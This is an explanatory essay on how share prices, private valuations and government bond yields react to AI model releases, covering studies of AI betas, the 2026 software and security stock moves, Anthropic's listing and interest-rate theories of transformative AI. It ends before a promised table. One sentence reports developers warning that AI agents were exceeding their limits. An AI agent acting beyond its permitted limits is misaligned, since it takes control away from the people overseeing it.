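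Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab (2026) use share prices to estimate the productivity gains that investors expect in software engineering, starting with how strongly each firm's shares move with an index of AI companies. Two hypothetical firms illustrate this kind of inference. Each is worth $10 billion, and the only difference is that one spends $500 million a year on software engineers and the other spends nothing. If good news about AI raises the first firm's shares by 5% more than the second's, investors have added $500 million more to the first firm's value. At a discount rate of 8%, that corresponds to a saving of $40 million a year, or 8% of the engineering bill.

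The weak assumption is that the firms differ only in their wage bills. Companies that employ many software engineers often sell software, which AI may also make cheaper. Their share prices would then reflect both the saving on costs and the threat to revenue, making the expected productivity gain look too small.

### Shares that move with AI use

Borri and colleagues look for shares that rise in weeks when people use AI more, rather than deciding in advance which firms AI should help. Their data come from the model marketplace OpenRouter and cover 380 trillion tokens sent through more than 400 models between January 2024 and April 2026. Weekly traffic grew from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion over that time. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's language model use. Developers and other sophisticated users are probably over-represented.

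They calculate the weekly growth in tokens, in money spent and in the number of users, put the three on a common scale and combine them into one "AI factor". The weights are the ones that capture as much as possible of the three series' joint movement, which turns out to be 56.5%. For each US share, they then fit

return = α + β(AI) × AI factor + β(market) × market return + error

to the latest 13 weeks. The coefficient β(AI) is the share's AI beta. Every week they re-estimate it and sort all shares into five groups of about 680. They then measure how much the group with the highest AI betas earns in the following week compared with the group with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight.

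Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the average gap between the top and bottom groups was 60.4 basis points a week. The top group earned 44.1 basis points a week more than a risk-free investment, and the bottom group earned 16.3 basis points less. The table gives the main result and the variations that weaken it most, with intervals calculated from the published t-statistics.

| Version of the test | Weekly gap (basis points) | Approximate 95% interval |
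|---|---|---|
| Main result | 60.4 | 19 to 102 |
| Leaving out weeks with a frontier release | 34.3 | 3 to 66 |
| Leaving out weeks with any major release | 33.1 | −6 to 72 |
| Controlling for chip shares when estimating AI beta | 35.0 | −4 to 74 |
| Giving every company equal weight | 29.3 | −1 to 60 |

The gap remained after adjusting for the technology sector, industry and public interest in AI as measured by Google searches. It was 51.6 basis points when the researchers built the factor from closed models alone, and 23.0 with open-weight models, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Outside the United States, the gap was 10 basis points in developed markets and 5 in emerging ones, where it was not statistically significant. In mainland China it was slightly negative.

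Borri and colleagues also collected the dates of 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of 36 releases by other developers. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, shares with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap falls to 0.9% and is significant only at the 10% level. From five days before a frontier release to ten days after it, the gap reached about 3.5%. Some of it appeared before the release, which is consistent with news leaking. Around the other 36 releases, the gap reached about 2%.

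If the 29 frontier releases fell in 29 different weeks, the gap in those weeks must have averaged about 130 basis points. Those weeks, roughly a quarter of all the weeks studied, would then account for almost 60% of the total.

### Payment for risk or a run of good news

The gap may be compensation for risk. A share with a high AI beta does badly when AI use grows more slowly than usual, and nobody knows how far the technology will spread. Investors who dislike that uncertainty would buy such shares only at a price low enough to give them a higher average return. That extra return should build up gradually, which is consistent with much of the gap appearing outside release weeks.

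The other explanation is that AI advanced faster than investors expected throughout 2024 and 2025, repeatedly lifting the shares of firms that benefit from it. The gap's concentration around releases favours this explanation. Its size does too, because 60.4 basis points a week adds up to about 31% a year before trading costs, several times the extra return investors have historically earned for holding shares instead of government bonds. It seems unlikely that investors demanded so much compensation for this one risk.

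The returns outside release weeks could still reflect changing expectations, since investors also learn about AI from company results, usage figures and spending plans. Borri and colleagues think their results are consistent with both changing expectations and payment for risk. Two years of rapid growth in AI use aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A longer sample would help, because a gap caused by surprises should shrink once investors' forecasts improve, while payment for risk should continue.

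The ranking of individual firms is less reliable than the average gap. Thirteen weeks is very little data for estimating three coefficients. Shares in the top and bottom groups had weekly standard deviations of around 8%, twice that of the middle group, so chance alone could shift a share's estimated weekly response to a typical change in AI use by about two percentage points in either direction. The average responses in those two groups are only about +2.9% and −3.4%, so many firms are probably there by chance.

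Some of the results are odd. Averaged over the whole period, the advertising-software company AppLovin had the highest AI beta in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia was near the top. The chip maker AMD and Estée Lauder were near the bottom. Technology companies averaged close to zero. Borri and colleagues' scores for occupations are also almost uncorrelated with the task-based scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues. A claim that "exposed" firms gained from AI therefore means little unless readers know which kind of exposure the researchers measured.

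### The software sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, a tool that lets its models carry out office tasks. One of them handled routine legal work such as reviewing contracts. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database as well as a news agency, closed about 16% lower. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost about 20%. RELX and Wolters Kluwer, two European publishers of legal and scientific information, lost about 14% and 13%. The S&P 500 fell less than 1%, so the broad market decline accounts for very little of these losses.

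Investors may have learned more from the plug-ins about Anthropic's plans than about its technology. The plug-ins contained no new model and mainly gave an existing one instructions and connections to other software. Until they came out, investors could hope that AI developers would sell models to software companies and let those companies make the finished products. A more obvious explanation is that investors expected Claude to take these companies' customers, but a tool that reviews contracts doesn't replace a database of court decisions that nobody else owns.

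Software shares were already falling. SAP and ServiceNow each lost about a tenth or more of their value on 29 January, after publishing results. Investors nervous about the whole industry may have treated the legal plug-in as a reason to sell shares they already wanted to get rid of.

Falls of this size don't require a belief that AI will soon replace anyone. If a company's profit grows at a constant rate g forever, the present-value formula simplifies to

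price = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 3%, the share is worth 20 times next year's profit. If investors lower g to 2%, it is worth 16.7 times, a fall of 17%. Lowering expected annual growth by one percentage point is therefore enough to explain the fall in Thomson Reuters' share price. Neither the plug-in nor the company's next few results could confirm or refute that lower forecast, so it is very hard to say whether the fall was an overreaction.

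### Security shares and the encryption warning

Later that February, Anthropic released a tool that searches computer code for security flaws, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each closed about 8% lower. On 3 December 2026, both gained about 13% after news that AI had become better at attacking encryption. Investors saw AI as a competitor for security work in February and as a source of attacks that customers would pay to stop in December, so knowing that AI had improved at security was not enough to predict whether their shares would rise or fall.

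The December news began on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards. An internal Claude model had discovered the results. Cloudflare called the work theoretical and said it did not affect systems in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

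On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the joint statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supported a faster switch. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries.

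Zscaler closed up 14.3% on Thursday, Palo Alto Networks 14.2% and Cloudflare 13.2%, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that a fund of security shares rose almost 10%. The S&P 500 gained 0.06%, so nearly all of these gains were abnormal returns.

Kiplinger attributes the gains to growing concern that AI can attack current encryption. That explanation fits the market's moves much better than relief that the agencies saw no immediate threat. Relief should have helped anyone who depends on encryption, but bitcoin fell to a two-year low, and large technology and financial shares weakened. Investors apparently gave more weight to the NSA's instruction than to its reassurance.

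The timing is harder to explain, because most of the reaction came overnight into Thursday although the news had been public since Wednesday afternoon. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported the advice at 1:37 p.m. in New York on Wednesday, with more than two hours of trading left. Prices published by 24/7 Wall St. imply that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks ended that day almost exactly where they had stood on Monday evening. By 9:50 a.m. on Thursday, both were up about 13% (24/7 Wall St., *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%*, 2026).

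Enthusiasm for the sector probably amplified the move. Shares in Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike had already more than doubled in 2026, according to *NSA schlägt Alarm* (2026), and on 30 November Cloudflare had gained 11.0% and Palo Alto Networks 10.2%. In September, security shares had also risen after Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI agents exceeding their limits. Castellano (2026), in *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom*, cautioned at the time that the companies had very different chances of winning contracts as a result. The same doubt applies to December, because the agencies gave investors no way to estimate how much new business their warning would bring, or which companies would get it. TheStreet Pro's *Palo Alto, Cloudflare Soar as NSA Warns of Cryptography Collapse* suggested that the market might be reacting more strongly than the facts justified.

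It is easy to attribute a price move to the wrong cause, as Salesforce shows. The company had just published a forecast that was disappointing, partly because of exchange rates, when its shares fell 11.3% shortly after trading opened on 3 December. 24/7 Wall St. described investors moving money out of application software and into security, but Salesforce closed only 4.9% lower.

### Alphabet and Gemini

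Alphabet is a listed company with a frontier model, so its share price should reflect investors' views of a release more directly. The table shows its closing price around the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

| Date | Alphabet | S&P 500 | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | +3.1% | −0.9% | Investors learn that Berkshire Hathaway has bought a stake |
| 18 November | −0.3% | −0.8% | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
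| 19 November | +3.0% | +0.4% | |
| 20 November | −1.2% | −1.6% | |
| 21 November | +3.5% | +1.0% | |
| 24 November | +6.3% | +1.5% | Hopes of an interest-rate cut lift technology shares |
| 25 November | +1.5% | +0.9% | Investors react to a report that Meta may use Google's chips |

From the close before Gemini 3's release to 25 November, Alphabet gained 13.5% and the S&P 500 1.4%. Early users praised the model, and its success weakened the fear that other companies' chatbots would displace Google's search engine. Gemini 3 probably contributed to the gain, but how much is unclear, because the price hardly moved on release day and the biggest rise came four trading days later, when nearly all technology shares rose. The Berkshire purchase had also already drawn other investors to the shares, and the chip report concerned a different business.

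The reactions to Google's earlier AI announcements also depended on what investors feared. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in a day after an advertisement for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, contained a factual mistake about a telescope. The mistake was weak evidence about the model's ability, but investors were already worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI. The shares rose about 5% the day after Google presented the first Gemini model in December 2023.

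None of these moves was as large as Alphabet's gain of about 9% on 3 September 2025, which came because a US judge had declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Search advertising still earned most of Alphabet's profit, so a court ruling could matter more to shareholders than a new model. The share price of a developer that sells little besides AI should show more clearly how investors react to AI announcements, but until recently the largest such developers were not publicly traded.

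### What private funding rounds could show

A private company's valuation changes only when it sells new shares. Anthropic's investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. It released several generations of Claude between the first and last valuations, so nobody can tell from these valuations which models impressed investors.

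Revenue growth explains much of the increase in Anthropic's valuation. Annualised revenue was over $5 billion in August 2025 and about $14 billion in February 2026. Because revenue grew faster than the valuation, the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from roughly 37 to 27. Better models surely helped to produce that revenue, but investors in the February round could see the sales and didn't have to judge the technology.

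The headline valuations also differ from market prices. Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. The valuations are calculated by multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares, as if employees' ordinary shares had the same protection. A few investors settle the terms in private over several weeks, and people who think the price is too high can't bet against it.

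### Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a record-breaking sale of new shares at $83 each. The table uses closing prices because reports of the early trading are confusing. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) says the shares rose above $100 for the first time on 30 November, but the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50. The approximate prices are calculated from reported percentage changes.

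| Date | Closing price | Change | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price | −2.3% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | −14.8% since 19 November | |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11.0% | |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.45% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +5.0% over two days | |
| 3 December | About $121.05 | +8.3% | +0.3% |

Estimates of the company's total value vary for the same reason. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put it on course for $2 trillion based on the opening price, which implies about 18 billion shares. With that many shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.74 trillion at its first close and $2.17 trillion on 3 December.

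Anthropic has not released a new frontier model since its shares began trading, so there is no share-price reaction to measure yet. Claude Fable 5.2 came out earlier in November, before trading began, so the first-day gain can't be a reaction to that release. A shortage of shares is a likelier cause. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the total, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

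The fall that followed also had no obvious link to ability, since Claude had not become worse in the meantime. *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026) reports that AI shares had been dropping on worries that their boom might be over. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 the next week.

The 15.9% jump in Anthropic's shares on 30 November has too many possible causes to be attributed to one. Anthropic's cryptography papers are a plausible cause. They were published that day, and shares in security companies rose while those in cryptocurrency companies fell, as happened again on 3 December. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) also records gains of more than 10% for Seagate and Western Digital, data storage companies unconnected with encryption, which suggests a wider recovery in AI-related shares. A proposal for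 federal AI policy by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also coincided with a rise in the shares, though EconoTimes cautions that the timing doesn't establish a cause.

The 8.3% rise in Anthropic's shares on 3 December is the best candidate for a reaction to capability news. It took them to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), while the Nasdaq Composite barely moved. The US government had just confirmed that AI companies were making discoveries important enough to change its advice on encryption. But the government spoke of several companies, so the news was not specific to Anthropic. Investors were also expecting the company to join the Nasdaq-100, which would oblige funds that track the index to buy its shares regardless of what its models can do. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicted that this would push the price up further.

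Even a large daily move is weak evidence for a share this new. Ten trading sessions are too few to estimate a market beta or the normal size of a daily change. The share had gained 11% and 16% in two of the four sessions before 3 December, so that day's 8.3% gain was not unusual in its short history. Early the next morning the price was down 5.45%, at $114.44, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. By then the shares had lost about 70% of the previous day's gain.

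## What government bond prices reveal

A share price depends on the profits investors expect and on how heavily they discount those profits. US government bonds, known as Treasuries, make fixed payments, so their prices depend almost entirely on how heavily investors discount them. Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds for this reason. If the price of a 20-year Treasury rises around a model release, better profit forecasts can't be the direct cause. Investors have changed either how much they value a dollar paid in 20 years or how much they trust the government to pay it.

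Share prices can also stay the same while beliefs about AI change a great deal. In the formula used earlier for a growing company, the price is next year's profit divided by (r − g). If faster growth raises g and the discount rate r by the same amount, the price doesn't change. A flat stock market could therefore mean that investors expect either very little or a great deal from AI.

Ordinary Treasuries pay fixed dollar amounts. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate, meaning a return after inflation. The gap between the two yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect.

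### Why rapid growth or extinction would raise interest rates

The main argument for reading beliefs about AI from bonds comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They consider two extreme outcomes: AI that speeds up world economic growth to at least 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. Their reasoning has five premises:

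1. An extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are.
2. People who expect to be much richer therefore have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow.
3. People who expect humanity to die out have little reason to save either.
4. When people want to save less, borrowers must offer higher interest rates.
5. Bond investors have a reasonable idea of how likely these outcomes are, and trade on it.

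If all five hold, long-term real interest rates should be high whenever investors expect either outcome before the bonds mature. The simplest version of the relationship is

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't be there to enjoy it.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption.
- σ is people's willingness to let their consumption vary over time. The lower it is, the more a given rate of growth raises interest rates.

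With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year gives a rate of 31%, far above anything in modern experience. If growth stayed at 1% but people expected a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise by about five percentage points and the interest rate would be about 7%.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the formula also subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2σ². Suppose investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 3%, but the standard deviation of that forecast rises from 2% to 15%. With σ at 1, the higher forecast adds one percentage point to the interest rate and the greater uncertainty subtracts 1.1, so the rate falls slightly even though expected growth has risen.

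The first premise has exceptions too. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that lifts all incomes equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps producing new goods so desirable that an extra dollar never loses its value. In both cases, rapid growth would not raise interest rates, though the risk of extinction still would.

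Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates on past data. Using inflation-linked bonds, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. This supports the argument where changes in growth are ordinary, but none of the data come from an economy growing at near 30% a year.

### What the level of interest rates can rule out

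Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post. They noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Rates have risen since. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought that investors would demand a far higher rate if they confidently expected 30% growth, but that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

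Interest rates can stay low even when investors see a substantial chance of very fast growth. Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, so a bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 55 cents. If investors were certain that 30% annual growth would begin in 20 years, the bond would be worth less than 5 cents. If they saw a 10% chance of this, it would be worth 50 cents and yield only 2.3%. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to 4.1%. On these assumptions, a yield of 2.75% is compatible with about a 21% chance of such growth. The yield rises so little because the bond's price is an average over possible futures, and those in which the payment is nearly worthless add almost nothing to it.

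Yields can also rise for reasons other than growth expectations. In May 2026 the yield on 30-year Treasuries reached its highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts attributed this partly to heavy borrowing by AI companies, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of central bank policy. The Dallas Fed (2026) cites Wall Street estimates that AI-related companies would sell about $300 billion of investment-grade (relatively safe) bonds during the year. Adjusted for maturity, that could add up to an eighth as much long-term debt as the Treasury's own sales.

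This borrowing probably explains only a small part of the rise. Yields on 10-year bonds rose 51 basis points between late February and late May, and the asset manager PIMCO (2026) attributed 38 of those to investors' expectations of higher short-term interest rates. It attributed the other 13 to the term premium, the extra return investors want for locking their money away. A glut of long-term bonds would raise yields mainly through the term premium. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that AI companies' bonds push up Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes, and that the yields on many of those bonds have been moving away from Treasury yields.

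### Yields around 30 model releases

Many things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed around releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers the 30 release dates described earlier, from November 2022 to December 2025. By the argument above, yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

Government bond yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after the models were released. For a bond with a single payment in 20 years, a 10 basis point fall in yield raises the price by about 2%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which would make sense if news of the models had leaked.

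Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). The forecast is for when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on several tests of knowledge. The table shows how often chance would produce changes in yields as large as the real ones, after allowing for the number of maturities tested. One test compares the releases with random dates, and the other shifts the price data in time.

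| Releases | Trading days either side | Random dates | Shifted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is good for the 15-day window and much weaker for the 30-day one. A clear result in one group and none in the other also doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is to rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and check whether yields moved in the same order. They tended to over the 15 days either side of a release, with a correlation of 0.50 for 10-year Treasuries and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS. Over 30 days the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

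Yields fell after good news but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already almost certain by late 2023.

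Share prices showed no comparable pattern. Apart from brief periods early in the window, the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved about as much as they did around random dates. But 30 releases are too few to rule out a sizeable effect on shares.

PIMCO found a move in the same direction with a simpler method. It looked at a forward rate, the real interest rate that investors can lock in today for a five-year period starting in five years, and added up the changes on 43 release days since January 2023. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days but rose by about 100 over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on all other days combined.

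### What the fall would mean for growth

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to work out how far beliefs would have to change to explain the fall. They looked at the real interest rate between 10 and 20 years ahead, on the assumption that AI's effects on growth would be under way by then. Compared with its usual movement, this rate fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. They set σ at 0.5, so each point of growth is worth two points of interest:

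0.098 = 2 × 0.049

The average bond market reaction to a release could be explained by investors lowering their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. It could also be explained by investors keeping that forecast and lowering their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. In this model, an extreme outcome is either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, because bonds are worthless in both. A change in uncertainty about growth would have had a stronger effect on more distant years, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that.

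Over 30 releases, the seemingly modest effect of each one adds up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk. The growth figure exceeds the entire 1% growth rate in the worked example. The risk figure implies that in November 2022 investors put the yearly risk at 2.9% or more, which is about one in four per decade. Both are hard to believe unless other news between releases pushed beliefs back up. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

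### Open-weight models

Björkegren repeated the exercise in January 2026 with many more open-weight models. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points after releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 after releases of open-weight models. The effect was close to zero when all 47 releases were pooled.

| | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 30 dates, flagship models, all closed | 47 models, 24 closed and 23 open-weight |
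| Developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | The same four plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral |
| Main window | 30 trading days either side, also 15 | 15 trading days either side, also 5 and 30 |
| What counts as normal | Changes around random dates in the same years | The average daily trend, with random dates as a check |
| Main comparison | Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later | Closed or open-weight |

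Björkegren's evidence is stronger for the fall after closed model releases than for the rise after open-weight ones. Chance would produce the fall at most about 1% of the time, compared with 4–8% for the rise, and in some of the other tests the rise was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. The difference between the two groups, 27 to 30 basis points, was more robust. The gap was about half as large for TIPS, at 15 to 18 basis points, because expected inflation also fell after closed releases and rose after open-weight ones.

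Björkegren checked whether other characteristics might explain the pattern, since open-weight models tend to be weaker and many come from China. Yields showed no clear difference in their response to models with higher user ratings or models closer to the frontier. Among open-weight models, there was also no clear difference between those from Chinese developers and the rest. If investors had been reacting to the technology itself, one would expect at least user ratings and closeness to the frontier to matter.

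The Metaculus forecast made no clear difference either, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Differences between the samples may explain the conflict. If good news lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open-weight, mixing the two would hide both effects. Björkegren's estimates differ slightly in that direction but are too imprecise to confirm it. However, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek and still found that yields fell when forecasts moved earlier, though with less statistical certainty. They did not add releases by Alibaba or Mistral, or the open-weight models from Google and OpenAI.

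### Lower growth or less fear

The most literal explanation is that investors expect AI to reduce consumption growth. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Farboodi suggests that investors may fear AI will displace workers and widen inequality, but says there is no specific evidence for this. If this explanation is right, professional forecasts of total consumption should fall after impressive releases, which none of the other explanations predicts. This explanation also has to account for why investors would become more pessimistic about growth just as forecasters predict that general AI will arrive sooner.

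Investors may instead have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of limitless wealth. This would raise the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity by the same percentage. Suppose the chance of extinction before a bond matures falls from 20% to 10%. The chance that someone will be alive to collect the payment rises from 80% to 90%, so both bonds should gain 12.5%. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer, so changing fears of extinction can be at most part of the explanation.

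### Gains that go to wealthy savers

Total consumption matters less if the people who buy bonds don't share in the gains. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets. Everyone else expects to earn less from future wages, so they want safe savings. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20%, which could help explain why share prices don't jump on good news.

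Ricardo Caballero, whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them produces more savings to be invested in safe assets. In his account, consumption can rise for almost everyone while yields fall.

PIMCO emphasises the fear of losing a job, which may lead workers to save more even if the economy as a whole is sure to grow. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that uncertainty played little part doesn't rule this out, because their model measures uncertainty about total consumption, not about who will get it.

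These theories depend heavily on their assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and the expectation of AI pushes interest rates up.

Under this group of explanations, unlike the others, the direction of the change should depend on who owns the gains. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open-weight models let many firms share them, and perhaps borrow to invest in using the models. This difference could produce the opposite movements that Björkegren found. That fit is the best reason to prefer these explanations, but it depends on the less certain half of those results. A stronger test would be whether growth forecasts rise after releases while yields fall.

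### Safer government debt

The last explanation concerns the US government's ability to pay its debts. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argues that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They use estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security. The total deficit would be $388 billion larger. (Lower interest costs presumably make up the rest of the difference.)

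Extra growth would have the opposite effect. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that another 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, or about 4% of the $32 trillion total. They put the matching fall in yields at 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. They also give two different figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

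Even so, investors' beliefs would have to change much less under this explanation than under the first. Lustig, Kung and Paron cite an average fall of 9 basis points in 10-year yields around 17 releases. At 70 basis points for every 0.1 points of growth, investors would have to raise their growth forecast by about 0.013 percentage points per release. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, which is easier to believe than a loss of 1.47.

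If safer debt were the cause, Treasuries should gain relative to bonds from other borrowers, and insurance against a US default should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found neither. The price of five-year default insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. Corporate bond yields fell too, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields did not widen after the releases that brought forecasts forward. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since good news about AI may also make companies that benefit from it safer borrowers.

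Part of the fall in yields seems to reflect a lower risk premium. PIMCO estimates that a smaller term premium accounts for about half of the decline in long-term yields around releases. Safer government debt would reduce the term premium, but so would greater demand for safe assets from savers. Björkegren's results are harder to reconcile with the safer-debt explanation, because growth from open-weight models should also help the government's finances.

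The budget benefit is uncertain. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects a total deficit of $24.4 trillion for 2027–2036, so $388 billion is less than 2% of the total. CBO's forecast already includes 0.1 percentage points a year of extra growth from AI, as Third Way (2026) points out, so any benefit to bondholders has to come from growth beyond that. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which debt stops growing relative to the economy in the most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

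Taxes may not keep pace with growth if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Fortune (2026) reports that individual income taxes provide 52% of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6%. Congress could also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003, when the cuts helped use up the surpluses of the late 1990s. But this explanation can hold even if investors don't expect the government to solve its debt problem. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that investors already pay less for the safety of Treasuries than before, and sell them on bad budget news. If so, a slightly better budget forecast could lower yields even while the debt keeps growing.

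## Whether market reactions follow measured progress

Market reactions could follow technical progress in direction, size and timing. The direction is right if good news about a model raises the shares of firms that stand to gain and lowers those of firms that stand to lose. The size is right if bigger surprises move a given firm's shares more. The timing is right if prices move when the information becomes public. A reaction can meet some of these conditions but not others. The fall in chip shares after DeepSeek's R1, for instance, had a defensible direction but came a week late.

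Researchers can test the direction of a market reaction only if they say beforehand which firms should gain, because almost any move can be explained afterwards. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes choosing announcements that make one specific ability credible, such as modernising old software, and comparing firms whose revenue or costs depend on that work with firms whose revenue and costs don't.

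### Why a flat price proves little

Since only surprises should move a share price, a large advance that everyone expected should leave it flat. If investors expected a 14-point ECI gain from Halden, the hypothetical developer, and its new model achieves that gain, they have no reason to trade. A flat price could also mean that investors pay no attention to AI models.

Investors who follow measured progress and those who are indifferent to it react differently when a model disappoints. If the new model is only five points better, investors who expected 14 will sell, while the indifferent ones will still do nothing. A test therefore needs a measure of what investors expected and must include some models that fell short.

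Investors could have predicted a good deal of AI progress just from when systems were released. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind 96 AI systems' scores on many benchmarks.

### Measuring the surprise

The ECI offers a simple forecast. Start from the last record and add the usual 14 points a year for the time since:

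expected score = last record + 14 × (days since that record ÷ 365)

surprise = measured score − expected score

The table applies this to recent releases, using the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI.

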